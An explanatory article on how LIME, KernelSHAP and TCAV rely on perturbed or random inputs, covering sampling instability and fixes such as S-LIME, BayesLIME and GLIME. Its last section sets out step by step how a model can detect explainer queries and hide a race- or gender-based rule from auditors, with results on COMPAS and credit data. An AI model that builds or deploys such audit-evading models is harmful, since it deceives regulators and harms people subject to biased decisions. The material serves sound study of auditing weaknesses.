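# How perturbed and random inputs mislead LIME, SHAP and concept-based explanations

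## How do explanation methods use perturbed and random inputs?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning research that studies what a trained model's outputs depend on. Many models in use, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, have too many internal parts for a person to follow how they reach a decision. A regulator who wants to know why such a model refused a loan therefore runs a second procedure, called an explainer. The explainer assigns a number, called an attribution, to the contribution of each input feature (such as an income, a word or a patch of an image) or of some broader concept.

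Explainers can reveal faults in a model that its accuracy does not. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but their new explainer, LIME, attributed one of its predictions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. Investigators also use explainers to look for discrimination by race or sex, but the model's builder may prefer that they find nothing.

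LIME, SHAP and TCAV, three widely used explanation methods, all rely on inputs other than the ones being explained. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of an input. TCAV compares examples of a concept, such as stripes, with random examples. If someone changes these extra inputs, or the model's outputs on them, the explanation can change even though the model's decisions on the inputs being explained stay the same.

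### LIME: a simple model fitted to perturbed copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one output at a time. It first rewrites the input $x$ as a list $x'$ of components that a person can recognise. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Every component present has the value 1 in $x'$.

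LIME then makes perturbed copies. It picks a number at random, draws that many components of $x'$ at random, and switches the others to 0. A word at 0 disappears from the text; a super-pixel at 0 turns grey. Each switched version $z'$ corresponds to a full input $z$, on which LIME runs the model and records the answer $f(z)$. Copies close to the original count for more, through the weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between inputs and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. What remains is to fit a surrogate model, a simple linear formula that reproduces the recorded answers as well as it can:

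$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{(z,z')\in\mathcal{Z}}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, and $f(z)$ is usually the probability it gives to one class. $G$ is the set of candidate surrogates, $g$ is one of them, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the collection of perturbed samples. The sum is a weighted squared error, which is large when the surrogate's outputs differ from the model's on samples near $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate that uses more than $K$ components, so the user has at most $K$ weights to read. The best surrogate, $\xi(x)$, is the explanation, and its coefficients are the attributions.

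A toy case shows the fit at work. Let a model have two features, $r$ and $u$, each 0 or 1, and let it always answer $r$. There are four possible inputs $(r,u)$. The model answers 0 on $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and 1 on $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Give all four the same weight, leave out the penalty, and take the surrogate $g=w_0+w_r r+w_u u$. The squared error is

$$w_0^2+(w_0+w_u)^2+(1-w_0-w_r)^2+(1-w_0-w_r-w_u)^2 .$$

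It reaches zero only at $w_0=0$, $w_r=1$ and $w_u=0$, so LIME gives $r$ the coefficient 1 and $u$ the coefficient 0, which correctly describes this model. With equal weights, each coefficient is also the difference between two average answers. The average is 1 when $r=1$ and 0 when $r=0$, a difference of 1. It is one half at either value of $u$, a difference of 0.

Suppose the input being explained was $(1,1)$, a real loan applicant. LIME generated the other three rows, and they carry as much weight in the fit as the real one. The explanation is correct because the model applies the same rule to generated inputs as to real ones. LIME relies on this but does not test it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating a surrogate's faithfulness and showing the user the result, but they compute the estimate on $\mathcal{Z}$, the perturbed samples, so a good score is evidence only about the model's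 behaviour on perturbed samples.

Those samples can be unrealistic. A text with half its words removed rarely reads like something a person would write. For tabular data, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) imitated LIME's perturbations by adding a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to every feature. This noise does not preserve the relationships between features, and it can turn a yes-or-no value into 0.37. The result is an off-manifold input, meaning one that the real data would not produce, and a model's owner may be able to recognise it as an explainer's query.

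LIME also has limits that don't depend on an adversary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No pattern of present and absent super-pixels can express that rule, because the tone covers the whole image. A linear surrogate will also fail where the model is highly nonlinear close to $x$. Each explanation also requires running the model many times. With 5,000 perturbed samples, explaining a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Users thus have a practical reason to draw fewer samples, but doing so makes the explanations vary more by chance.

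### KernelSHAP: missing features and background data

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides credit using a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to split the proceeds of a joint venture among its members according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features of an input as the members and the model's output as the proceeds.

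The rule requires the model's output for groups in which some features are missing, and most models cannot run with blanks. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, fills each blank from background data, a set of reference inputs. For a group $S$ of features that keep their real values, it takes the average

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}),$$

where $b$ runs over the $B$ background inputs, $x_S$ stands for the features kept from $x$, and $b_{\bar S}$ for the features copied in from $b$. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

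$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

with $F$ the set of all features and $M$ their number. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features line up in random order, so $\phi_i$ is the average addition that $i$ makes over all orders of arrival.

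From this follows the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i .$$

The constant $\phi_0$ is the average output over the background data, so the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output. Suppose the background data for the toy model that outputs $r$ contains each of the four possible inputs once. The average output is then one half. For the input $(1,1)$ the output is 1, so SHAP assigns one half to $r$ and zero to $u$. LIME's coefficient for $r$ was 1 because it measures the effect of switching $r$ from 0 to 1, whereas SHAP measures the difference from the average output.

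Despite its name, local accuracy constrains only the sum of the attributions, not how that sum is divided among the features. It holds for every model and every choice of background data, so an auditor who confirms that the attributions add up learns nothing about whether the right feature got the credit.

Computing the formula exactly means evaluating $2^M$ groups, which for 20 features is already more than a million. KernelSHAP avoids this by turning the problem into the same kind of regression as LIME's. It samples groups, writes each as a string $z'$ of ones (kept) and zeros (replaced), and fits a linear surrogate without a complexity penalty, using the weight

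$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of ones. With four features, a group of one or three kept features has weight 1/4 and a group of two has weight 1/8, so nearly empty and nearly full groups count most. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full group, which forces the surrogate to match the average output and the actual output exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that this regression, run over all groups, returns the Shapley values. LIME's weights, which its designers chose by judgement, do not, and local accuracy can fail under them.

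KernelSHAP's attributions also depend on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and the input $(1,1)$. If the only reference is $(0,0)$, changing either feature alone leaves the output at zero, and each feature receives one half. If the reference is $(1,0)$, the first feature already has its final value, so the Shapley formula gives all the credit to the second. Neither result is a mistake, since they compare the same output with different references, but whoever chooses the reference has some control over the explanation.

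The same toy model shows how off-manifold inputs arise in SHAP. If the two features are always equal in the real data, then $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ never occur, yet the formula needs the model's output on both. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through the expected output given the known features, which would account for this link, but they then simplify the calculation by treating the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about which approach is better. Some prefer to draw replacement values without regard to the known features, because this isolates what the model itself responds to. Opponents who work on financial risk object that the model is then evaluated on cases that never arise. In practice, the default is to assume independence, and analysts often reduce the background data too. Slack and colleagues, for example, ran KernelSHAP with ten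 background inputs, the centres of ten clusters in the data.

### TCAV: examples of a concept against random examples

Questions about a model often concern something broader than individual pixels or columns. A score for each pixel is little help to someone who wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) for such questions.

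The user gathers concept examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and non-concept examples, such as random photographs. Neither set has to come from the model's training data, and Kim and colleagues obtained usable results for some concepts with 30 pictures from a search engine. The user then picks a layer $l$ of the neural network and runs both sets through the network. For each picture, the activations of the layer's neurons form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

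A linear classifier trained on these points finds a flat boundary between the striped pictures and the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector at right angles to this boundary (its normal vector) that points towards the striped side. Its direction depends on both sets of pictures because the boundary separates them.

TCAV next takes a photograph $x$ of a zebra and measures how the network's score for "zebra" responds to a tiny step along the CAV. This is a directional derivative:

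$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\bigr)-h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C^l .$$

In this formula $C$ is the concept (stripes), $k$ the class (zebra), $f_l(x)$ the activations that $x$ produces in layer $l$, and $v_C^l$ the CAV, scaled to length 1. The function $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the score for class $k$, and $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is its gradient. A positive $S$ means that more "stripedness" in the layer would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this holds:

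$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{n_{+}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs in the class and $n_{+}$ the number of those with a positive $S$. If $S$ is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Only the sign of $S$ matters, so a barely positive response counts as much as a strong one; a magnitude version averages the size of the effect instead.

The CAV's direction can determine whether a photograph counts towards the score, even in a layer with just two neurons. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is $(2,-1)$, the CAV $(0.6,\,0.8)$ gives a derivative of $1.2-0.8=0.4$, and the photograph counts. The CAV $(0.28,\,0.96)$, about 21 degrees away, gives $0.56-0.96=-0.4$, and the same photograph in the same network no longer counts. Any set of pictures yields some CAV, even a set chosen at random, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test over repeated runs with different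 random examples.

Without tampering, TCAV can recover what a network uses. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on captions would do badly. For cabs and cucumbers, the classes whose results they describe, the TCAV scores closely followed the networks' performance on this test. Fifty people also looked at saliency maps of the same networks (images that mark the influential pixels) and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The test covers very few classes and a concept that is easy to isolate, so it shows that TCAV can work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

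### Access, chance and what an adversary may control

LIME and KernelSHAP are model-agnostic because they need only a model's outputs on chosen inputs. An outside auditor can therefore run them on a system that a company exposes only through a query service. TCAV works only on neural networks. It does not require retraining or modifying the network, but it needs a layer's activations and the gradients of everything above that layer, so an owner can prevent its use by refusing access to them. Slack and colleagues consider an owner who wants to deploy a biased classifier for bail, parole or credit decisions and has to give customers and regulators query access. This owner cannot stop them from auditing the classifier but controls the outputs that the audit relies on.

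All three methods also involve chance. LIME draws its perturbed copies at random, KernelSHAP samples groups of features, and TCAV starts from random examples. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples carry little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and identifies several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to publish the number of samples and the random seed (the starting value that fixes a computer's random draws) with any sampled attribution, because nobody can reproduce the attribution without them.

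Random noise of this kind has no target, and its effects shrink as the draws accumulate. When an analyst estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so a hundred times as many cut the typical error to a tenth. An optimised perturbation can look like random noise, but it is the product of a search. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes an early attack by Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues on explainers that use gradients. The attacker repeatedly shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that alters the explanation most, while keeping each pixel within a set limit of its original value and the predicted class unchanged. More draws do not protect against this change, because it is already in the input when the explainer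 starts. Keeping the model's internals secret does not guarantee safety either, since later attacks found suitable perturbations without access to the model.

Baniecki and Biecek classify attacks by what the adversary changes. Their list includes the input, the data, the model and the explainer, which a dishonest party can replace with one that gives more favorable explanations. They do not list the random draw, but a party who is allowed to rerun an explainer and publish only one result can also choose among draws.

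| What the adversary controls | How the explanation can mislead | What stays unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It follows one rule on real inputs and another on the explainer's queries | The input explained and the explainer |
| The input explained | An optimised perturbation shifts the attributions while the predicted class holds | The model and the explainer |
| The reference data or examples | Selected background data alter SHAP's averages; altered concept or non-concept examples turn the CAV | The model and the input explained |
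| The random draw | Someone repeats the run with new seeds and reports the most convenient result | The model, the input explained and the reference data |

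## How much does a LIME explanation change through random sampling alone?

Running LIME twice on the same input, with the same model and settings, can produce two different explanations, because each run draws new perturbed copies of the input. The size of the difference depends heavily on the task. It is often too small to change which features rank highest for a table with a dozen features, but for a model with hundreds of features, two runs may agree on only about half of the features they list. An auditor needs to know how large this variation is before treating a change in an explanation as a sign of manipulation.

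### What repeated runs show

Researchers measure this variation by redrawing the perturbed samples, with everything else held fixed, and comparing the resulting feature rankings. One common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs rank the features identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages this correlation over all pairs of runs.

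In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then used LIME and KernelSHAP to explain its outputs for 120 people. LIME drew 5,000 perturbed copies per explanation, and KernelSHAP sampled 1,500 groups of features. The median correlation between repeated runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and with either method a typical pair of runs agreed completely on the top three features. Age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.44 percentage points between runs with LIME and 0.09 with KernelSHAP.

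KernelSHAP had the larger budget in this comparison because it averaged the model's output over 40 background inputs for every group. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, gave LIME and SHAP the same number of samples and the same background data, and ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets. They then counted how many of the top-ranked features had attributions that stayed clearly separate across runs. For random forests on two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically identical attributions every time, and LIME's reliable ranking was shorter than SHAP's for every input. The gap was narrower on a heart disease dataset, where LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 36% of inputs.

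LIME varied more in earlier experiments with fewer samples. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on breast cancer data with 30 features. They ran LIME 100 times to find the five most important features behind one prediction, using 1,000 perturbed copies each time. Only three features appeared in every list. In a further 20 runs, the same two features always ranked in the top two, but their order varied. They report an average agreement between runs of 0.61 on the first place, which corresponds to one feature ranking first in 15 runs and the other in 5.

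The same researchers also explained a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points, or 600 features. They compared lists of top features using the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Across 50 patients, the index averaged 0.54 for the first feature alone and 0.34 for the top five, so two typical lists of five shared only two or three features. For the breast cancer model, the averages over 50 cases were 0.90 for the first feature and 0.80 for the top five.

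LIME's stability depends on the type of model as well as the number of features, so a stability figure from one model is a poor guide to another. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the random forest with a support vector machine, the top-five index for one case was 0.18, compared with 0.55 for a small neural network. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) also reports that the datasets on which LIME was stable often differed from one kind of classifier to another.

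### Why the runs differ

LIME estimates its coefficients from a finite sample, so each coefficient carries a sampling error. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, derive an approximation for its variance when each component has an even chance of being present:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i)\approx\frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of perturbed samples, $\bar{\pi}$ is their average weight, and $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error on them. The variance is proportional to $1/N$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. It also rises with $s^2$, so explanations are less stable when a linear formula fits the model badly.

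Suppose that $s^2=0.01$ and $\bar{\pi}=0.4$. With 1,000 samples the variance is 0.0001, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.01. Now take two features whose coefficients would settle at 0.30 and 0.29 if LIME could sample forever. If their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a single run puts them in the wrong order with the following probability:

| Perturbed samples | Standard error of each coefficient | Chance of the wrong order |
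|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 24% |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 16,000 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |

The order in which LIME selects nearly equal features can change between runs, even when the model is simple. Zhou and colleagues showed this with LASSO, the regression method that LIME often uses to choose its features. LASSO adds features one at a time, starting with the one that correlates most strongly with the model's output. They applied it to the formula $x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$, with no noise and 1,000 random samples, and it selected $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs. If two features matter equally, no sample size will settle their order, and the instability accurately reflects the tie.

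The weights can also leave LIME with far fewer useful samples than it drew. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give the example of an image with 20 super-pixels and a kernel width $\sigma$ of 0.25, LIME's default for images. A copy with half its super-pixels switched off gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and even a copy with one switched off gets only about $10^{-7}$. About 2 in 100,000 random copies have at most one super-pixel off, so a run with 1,000 samples has roughly a 2% chance of including even one such copy.

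Tiny weights cause another problem because the LIME software usually fits its surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the weighted error. When the weights are almost zero, so is the error term, and the penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero. The ranking of these coefficients then depends largely on chance. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues compared the 20 highest-ranked super-pixels across ten seeds and found a Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples.

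These weights are so extreme partly because Tan and colleagues measure distance by counting the super-pixels that are off. Some versions of LIME use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists of ones and zeros. A copy with half its super-pixels off then lies at a distance of about 0.29 and, with the same kernel width, has a weight of about 0.25. Image explanations can also be much more stable than Tan and colleagues found. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 images. The rankings of the ten strongest super-pixels had an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies use different measures, so 0.4 and 0.889 can't be compared exactly, but the gap is a reason not to treat 0.4 as typical of LIME.

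### Methods that reduce or report the variation

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, decides during the run whether it has enough samples. Each time LASSO is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates and tests whether a fresh sample would probably lead to the same choice. If the test is inconclusive, it calculates a larger sample size,

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2,$$

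and starts the selection again. In this formula $n$ is the current number of samples, $p_n$ is the p-value of the test, $\alpha$ is the highest p-value that the user accepts, and $Z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. With 1,000 samples, a p-value of 0.2 and a limit of 0.05, S-LIME would ask for about 3,800. The user also sets a maximum, since a tie between two features could otherwise keep the procedure running forever.

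S-LIME raised the average top-five Jaccard index on the breast cancer data from 0.80 to 0.84, using a maximum of 10,000 samples. The gain was larger on the sepsis data, from 0.34 to 0.99, but the maximum there was 100,000. Plain LIME used 1,000 samples in both cases, so much of the improvement comes from additional queries to the model, and S-LIME's own contribution is a method for determining when they are necessary.

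Slack and colleagues instead report the uncertainty with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which calculate a credible interval, or range of plausible values, for each of the surrogate's coefficients. The central estimates are the same as those of LIME and KernelSHAP. As a check, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbed samples and counted how often the intervals contained the coefficient that the same method gave with 10,000 samples. Depending on the dataset, they did in 91% to 97% of cases for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP.

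The same calculation predicts how many samples a given precision requires. In the example above, an interval of ±0.01 around the estimate needs about 3,840 samples. For images of a handwritten 4, the predictions ranged from 200 to 5,000 additional samples at the loosest precision tested, and up to 20,000 at stricter levels. A single default sample size therefore wastes queries on some inputs and leaves the explanations of others unstable. Slack and colleagues also report that their methods are 53% more stable than the originals on average, but that figure comes from comparing explanations of slightly different inputs, not repeated runs on one input.

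GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, changes which copies the explainer draws. One version, GLIME-Binomial, draws copies close to the original more often than LIME does and weights all copies equally. It keeps each super-pixel with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, and with unlimited samples it would give the same explanation as LIME. In the ImageNet experiment, it gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples at the default kernel width.

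That result calls for caution, because at $\sigma=0.25$ the formula keeps each super-pixel with a probability of about 0.9999999. A run of 400 samples on an image with 20 super-pixels would almost always consist of 400 unaltered images. The explanations from such runs would be identical, but they would contain no information about which super-pixels matter. The comparison at wider kernels is more informative. At $\sigma=1$ the method keeps 73% of super-pixels, and Tan and colleagues found that it still needed fewer samples than LIME for similar stability. They also prove that GLIME-Binomial needs at most a polynomial number of samples in the number of super-pixels, whereas their guarantee for LIME requires an exponential number. Both are upper bounds on the samples needed, however, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a polynomial bound for LIME without the ridge penalty.

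Other methods replace random perturbations with real data. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports a Jaccard index across runs of 0.79 for LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME, and 1 for both its own method and an older one called DLIME. A method that makes no random draws can easily produce the same explanation every time, and this is not evidence that the explanation is right. Zhou and colleagues add that DLIME needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have, and that it works less well when few real examples lie near the input.

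### Why more samples do not correct a manipulated answer

An explanation can be wrong because the sample was too small, or because the explainer is converging on the wrong value. Let $\beta$ be a feature's true effect on the model's decisions about real inputs, and $\beta_\infty$ the coefficient that LIME would reach with unlimited samples. The expected squared error of an estimate $\hat\beta$ is then approximately

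$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\beta-\beta)^2\bigr]\approx(\beta_\infty-\beta)^2+\frac{V}{N},$$

where $V/N$ is the sampling variance. More samples shrink only the second term. The first can be large without any adversary, for instance when a straight line fits the model poorly, but an adversary can choose its size and direction.

Suppose the owner of the toy model that always returns $r$ changes it to return $u$ whenever it detects an explainer's query. The decision for the real applicant $(1,1)$ stays the same, because both rules give 1. On the three generated inputs the model now returns $u$, so LIME gives $u$ a coefficient of 1 and $r$ a coefficient of 0. This surrogate fits every recorded output exactly. Repeated runs agree, S-LIME clearly selects $u$, and BayesLIME's interval is very narrow but centred on the wrong value. A complicated model that had not been manipulated would leave a larger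 fitting error and a wider interval, so the manipulated explanation can look more trustworthy.

The check on BayesLIME's intervals cannot detect this problem, because it treats the coefficients from 10,000 samples as the truth, and the model's outputs for those samples would be manipulated in the same way. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are probably still vulnerable to this kind of attack if they keep the original ways of perturbing inputs. They also propose querying the model where the surrogate is least certain, but this is meant to reduce the number of queries, not to make them harder to recognise.

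Repeated runs are still useful for ruling out chance. Patel recommends comparing any change in an explanation with the change between repeated runs of the same explainer on the same model and input. In the census experiment, Patel grouped ages into bins in six ways, and in four of them LIME's attribution for age moved no more than it did between two ordinary runs. However, an auditor who has only had access to a manipulated model has no explanation from an unmanipulated model to use as a reference.

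### What someone can gain by choosing the random seed

A company that runs LIME on its own model can try many seeds and publish the explanation it likes best. None of these experiments tested this directly, but their results suggest how much choice the company would have. In the breast cancer example, about a quarter of runs reversed the two leading features, so a company that preferred the less common order would have a 94% chance of finding it within ten runs. It could also look for a run in which an inconvenient feature didn't appear in fourth or fifth place. It would have much more choice with the sepsis model, because even the first feature often changed.

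Choosing a seed has a limited effect on a large coefficient. In the numerical example, the coefficient was 0.30 with a standard error of 0.01, so the lowest result in 1,000 runs would typically be about 0.27. The company could not make the feature look irrelevant this way, and a larger sample would narrow the range of results further. TCAV users can similarly choose among sets of random examples.

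Publishing the seed makes the explanation reproducible, but the company may have picked that seed after trying many. It is safer for the auditor to choose the seed and report the spread of results over several runs. If the company learns the seed and settings before the audit, it can generate the exact perturbed copies that LIME will make of a known input and prepare the model's outputs for them. Drawing the seed after the company hands over the model prevents this, but the company could still have built the model to respond differently to any query that looks unlike real data.

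## How can a model hide what it uses by recognising an explainer's queries?

A model's owner can mislead an explainer without knowing which random numbers it will draw, because the explainer's queries, taken together, look different from real data. Slack and colleagues used this difference in 2019 to design the scaffolding attack, which puts two rules inside one model. The model applies a biased rule to real people and a harmless one to queries from LIME and SHAP. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) compares the attack to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The paper attributes the problem to the way LIME and SHAP draw their samples, and proposes more realistic ones.

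### Building a model with two rules

The owner of a biased classifier has to let regulators and customers query it, and expects them to run an explainer to check whether a sensitive feature, such as race, ranks high. The owner starts with the classifier and a sample of the real data it will be used on.

Slack and colleagues used the COMPAS dataset to test whether explainer queries stand out from real data. The news organisation ProPublica collected these records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to study a risk score for reoffending. Slack and colleagues added LIME's random noise to the records and plotted the real and noisy records together using principal component analysis, which compresses many features into the few combinations that vary most. The two groups were distributed very differently, even in two dimensions. A classifier that sees every feature has more information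 than the plot, so it should separate them more easily.

The owner builds this classifier, the perturbation detector, as follows:

1. Perturb each real record in the way the target explainer would, by adding noise for LIME or filling in background values for SHAP.
2. Label the original records as real and the perturbed copies as queries. A copy that happens to match a real record keeps the label "real".
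3. Train an ordinary classifier to predict these labels. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 trees.

The complete model first runs the detector on an input $x$ and then picks a rule:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if the detector classifies } x \text{ as real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless rule, such as one that uses only a decoy feature. The owner can wrap any classifier this way without retraining it. Baniecki and Biecek therefore list the attack separately from those that adjust a neural network's weights until its explanations change.

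LIME's explanation of such a model accurately summarises the answers that LIME recorded, but it misleads an auditor who wants to know about decisions on real people. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by the principle that the explanation of a real decision should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP violate this principle by design.

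### How accurate the detector has to be

In the two-feature example, the model returns the sensitive feature $r$ for real inputs and the decoy feature $u$ for queries. The earlier calculation assumed that it detects every query. Suppose instead that the detector recognises a share $q$ of them at random. The model then returns $u$ with probability $q$ and $r$ with probability $1-q$, so its average answer to a query is

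$$\mathbb{E}[e(r,u)]=q\,u+(1-q)\,r .$$

This formula is linear, so LIME's expected coefficients are $q$ for the decoy and $1-q$ for the sensitive feature. If the detector recognises 70% of queries, these are 0.7 and 0.3. KernelSHAP's expected attributions are in the same proportion. For the input $(1,1)$ and the same four background inputs as before, they are $q/2$ for the decoy and $(1-q)/2$ for the sensitive feature.

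The coefficients change gradually with $q$, but the ranking changes abruptly when $q$ passes one half. With 1,000 equally weighted samples spread evenly over the four combinations of $r$ and $u$, the sensitive feature ranks first in about 99% of runs if the detector recognises 45% of queries. If it recognises 55%, the decoy ranks first in about 99% of runs. An auditor who looks only at the top feature could see no warning sign as the detector approaches 45%, then miss the bias in almost every run once it reaches 55%.

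Slack and colleagues measured the relationship on COMPAS by training detectors of varying quality and counting how often race remained the top feature. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are queries) and recall (the share of queries that the detector flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

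LIME withstood the weaker detectors but was very vulnerable once the detector's F1 exceeded about 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at an F1 of about 0.45 but changed more gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment in *SHLIME*, which proposes combining the two explainers. They found a sharp change for LIME above 0.75 and a gradual one for SHAP from about 0.5. Since they mostly used the original code, their results confirm that the experiment is repeatable but are weaker evidence about whether a different implementation would have the same thresholds.

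These thresholds do not translate directly into values of $q$, because $q$ in the example is the detector's recall, while F1 also depends on how many real inputs the detector flags by mistake. On a test set with equal numbers of queries and real inputs, a detector that flags half the queries and no real inputs has an F1 of 0.67, and so does one that flags everything. The first leaves the sensitive feature and the decoy tied, while the second produces a model that never uses the sensitive feature, even for real people.

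Real detectors are also most likely to miss queries that resemble real data, and the explainers give some of these extra weight. LIME gives more weight to samples close to the input, so a detector could recognise most queries and still miss many of those that most affect the fit. This may be why attacks on LIME failed even with detectors whose F1 was well above 0.5.

KernelSHAP gives large weights to queries that keep nearly all of the real record's values. With ten features, about a fifth of the total weight falls on queries that replace only one. Many of these describe a plausible person, and if a detector mistakes them for real records, the sensitive feature keeps part of its attribution. LIME's noise changes every feature in a query, which gives a detector many signs to learn from, so it may start to recognise most queries at the same time. These differences could explain why LIME fails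 suddenly and SHAP more slowly, although Slack and colleagues did not test the cause of either.

### Results on criminal justice and credit data

The main experiments used COMPAS and two other datasets. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, whose share of white residents ranges from 2.68% to 99.63%, and labels each by whether its violent crime rate is above the median. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men, and labels them as good or bad customers. Slack and colleagues built each attack using 90% of the records and tested it on the remaining 10%.

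Each biased rule used a single feature. For COMPAS, the rule returned 1 for African American defendants and 0 for everyone else. The rule for Communities and Crime also used only race, and the one for German Credit used only gender. The harmless rule for German Credit used an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. For the other two datasets, Slack and colleagues added invented decoy features that were uncorrelated with race. The harmless rule used one of these in some runs and combined two in others.

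| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one decoy: decoy ranks first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one decoy: sensitive feature loses first place | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP, two decoys: sensitive feature loses first place | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Fidelity of the model built against LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fidelity of the model built against SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

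The attack hid the bias from LIME almost completely. For one COMPAS defendant, the coefficient of race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. Across the test data, the sensitive feature ranked second or third only about as often as features that neither rule used, so an auditor who read further down the list would have had no reason to suspect it. When the attack used two decoys, they took the top two places in nearly every LIME explanation.

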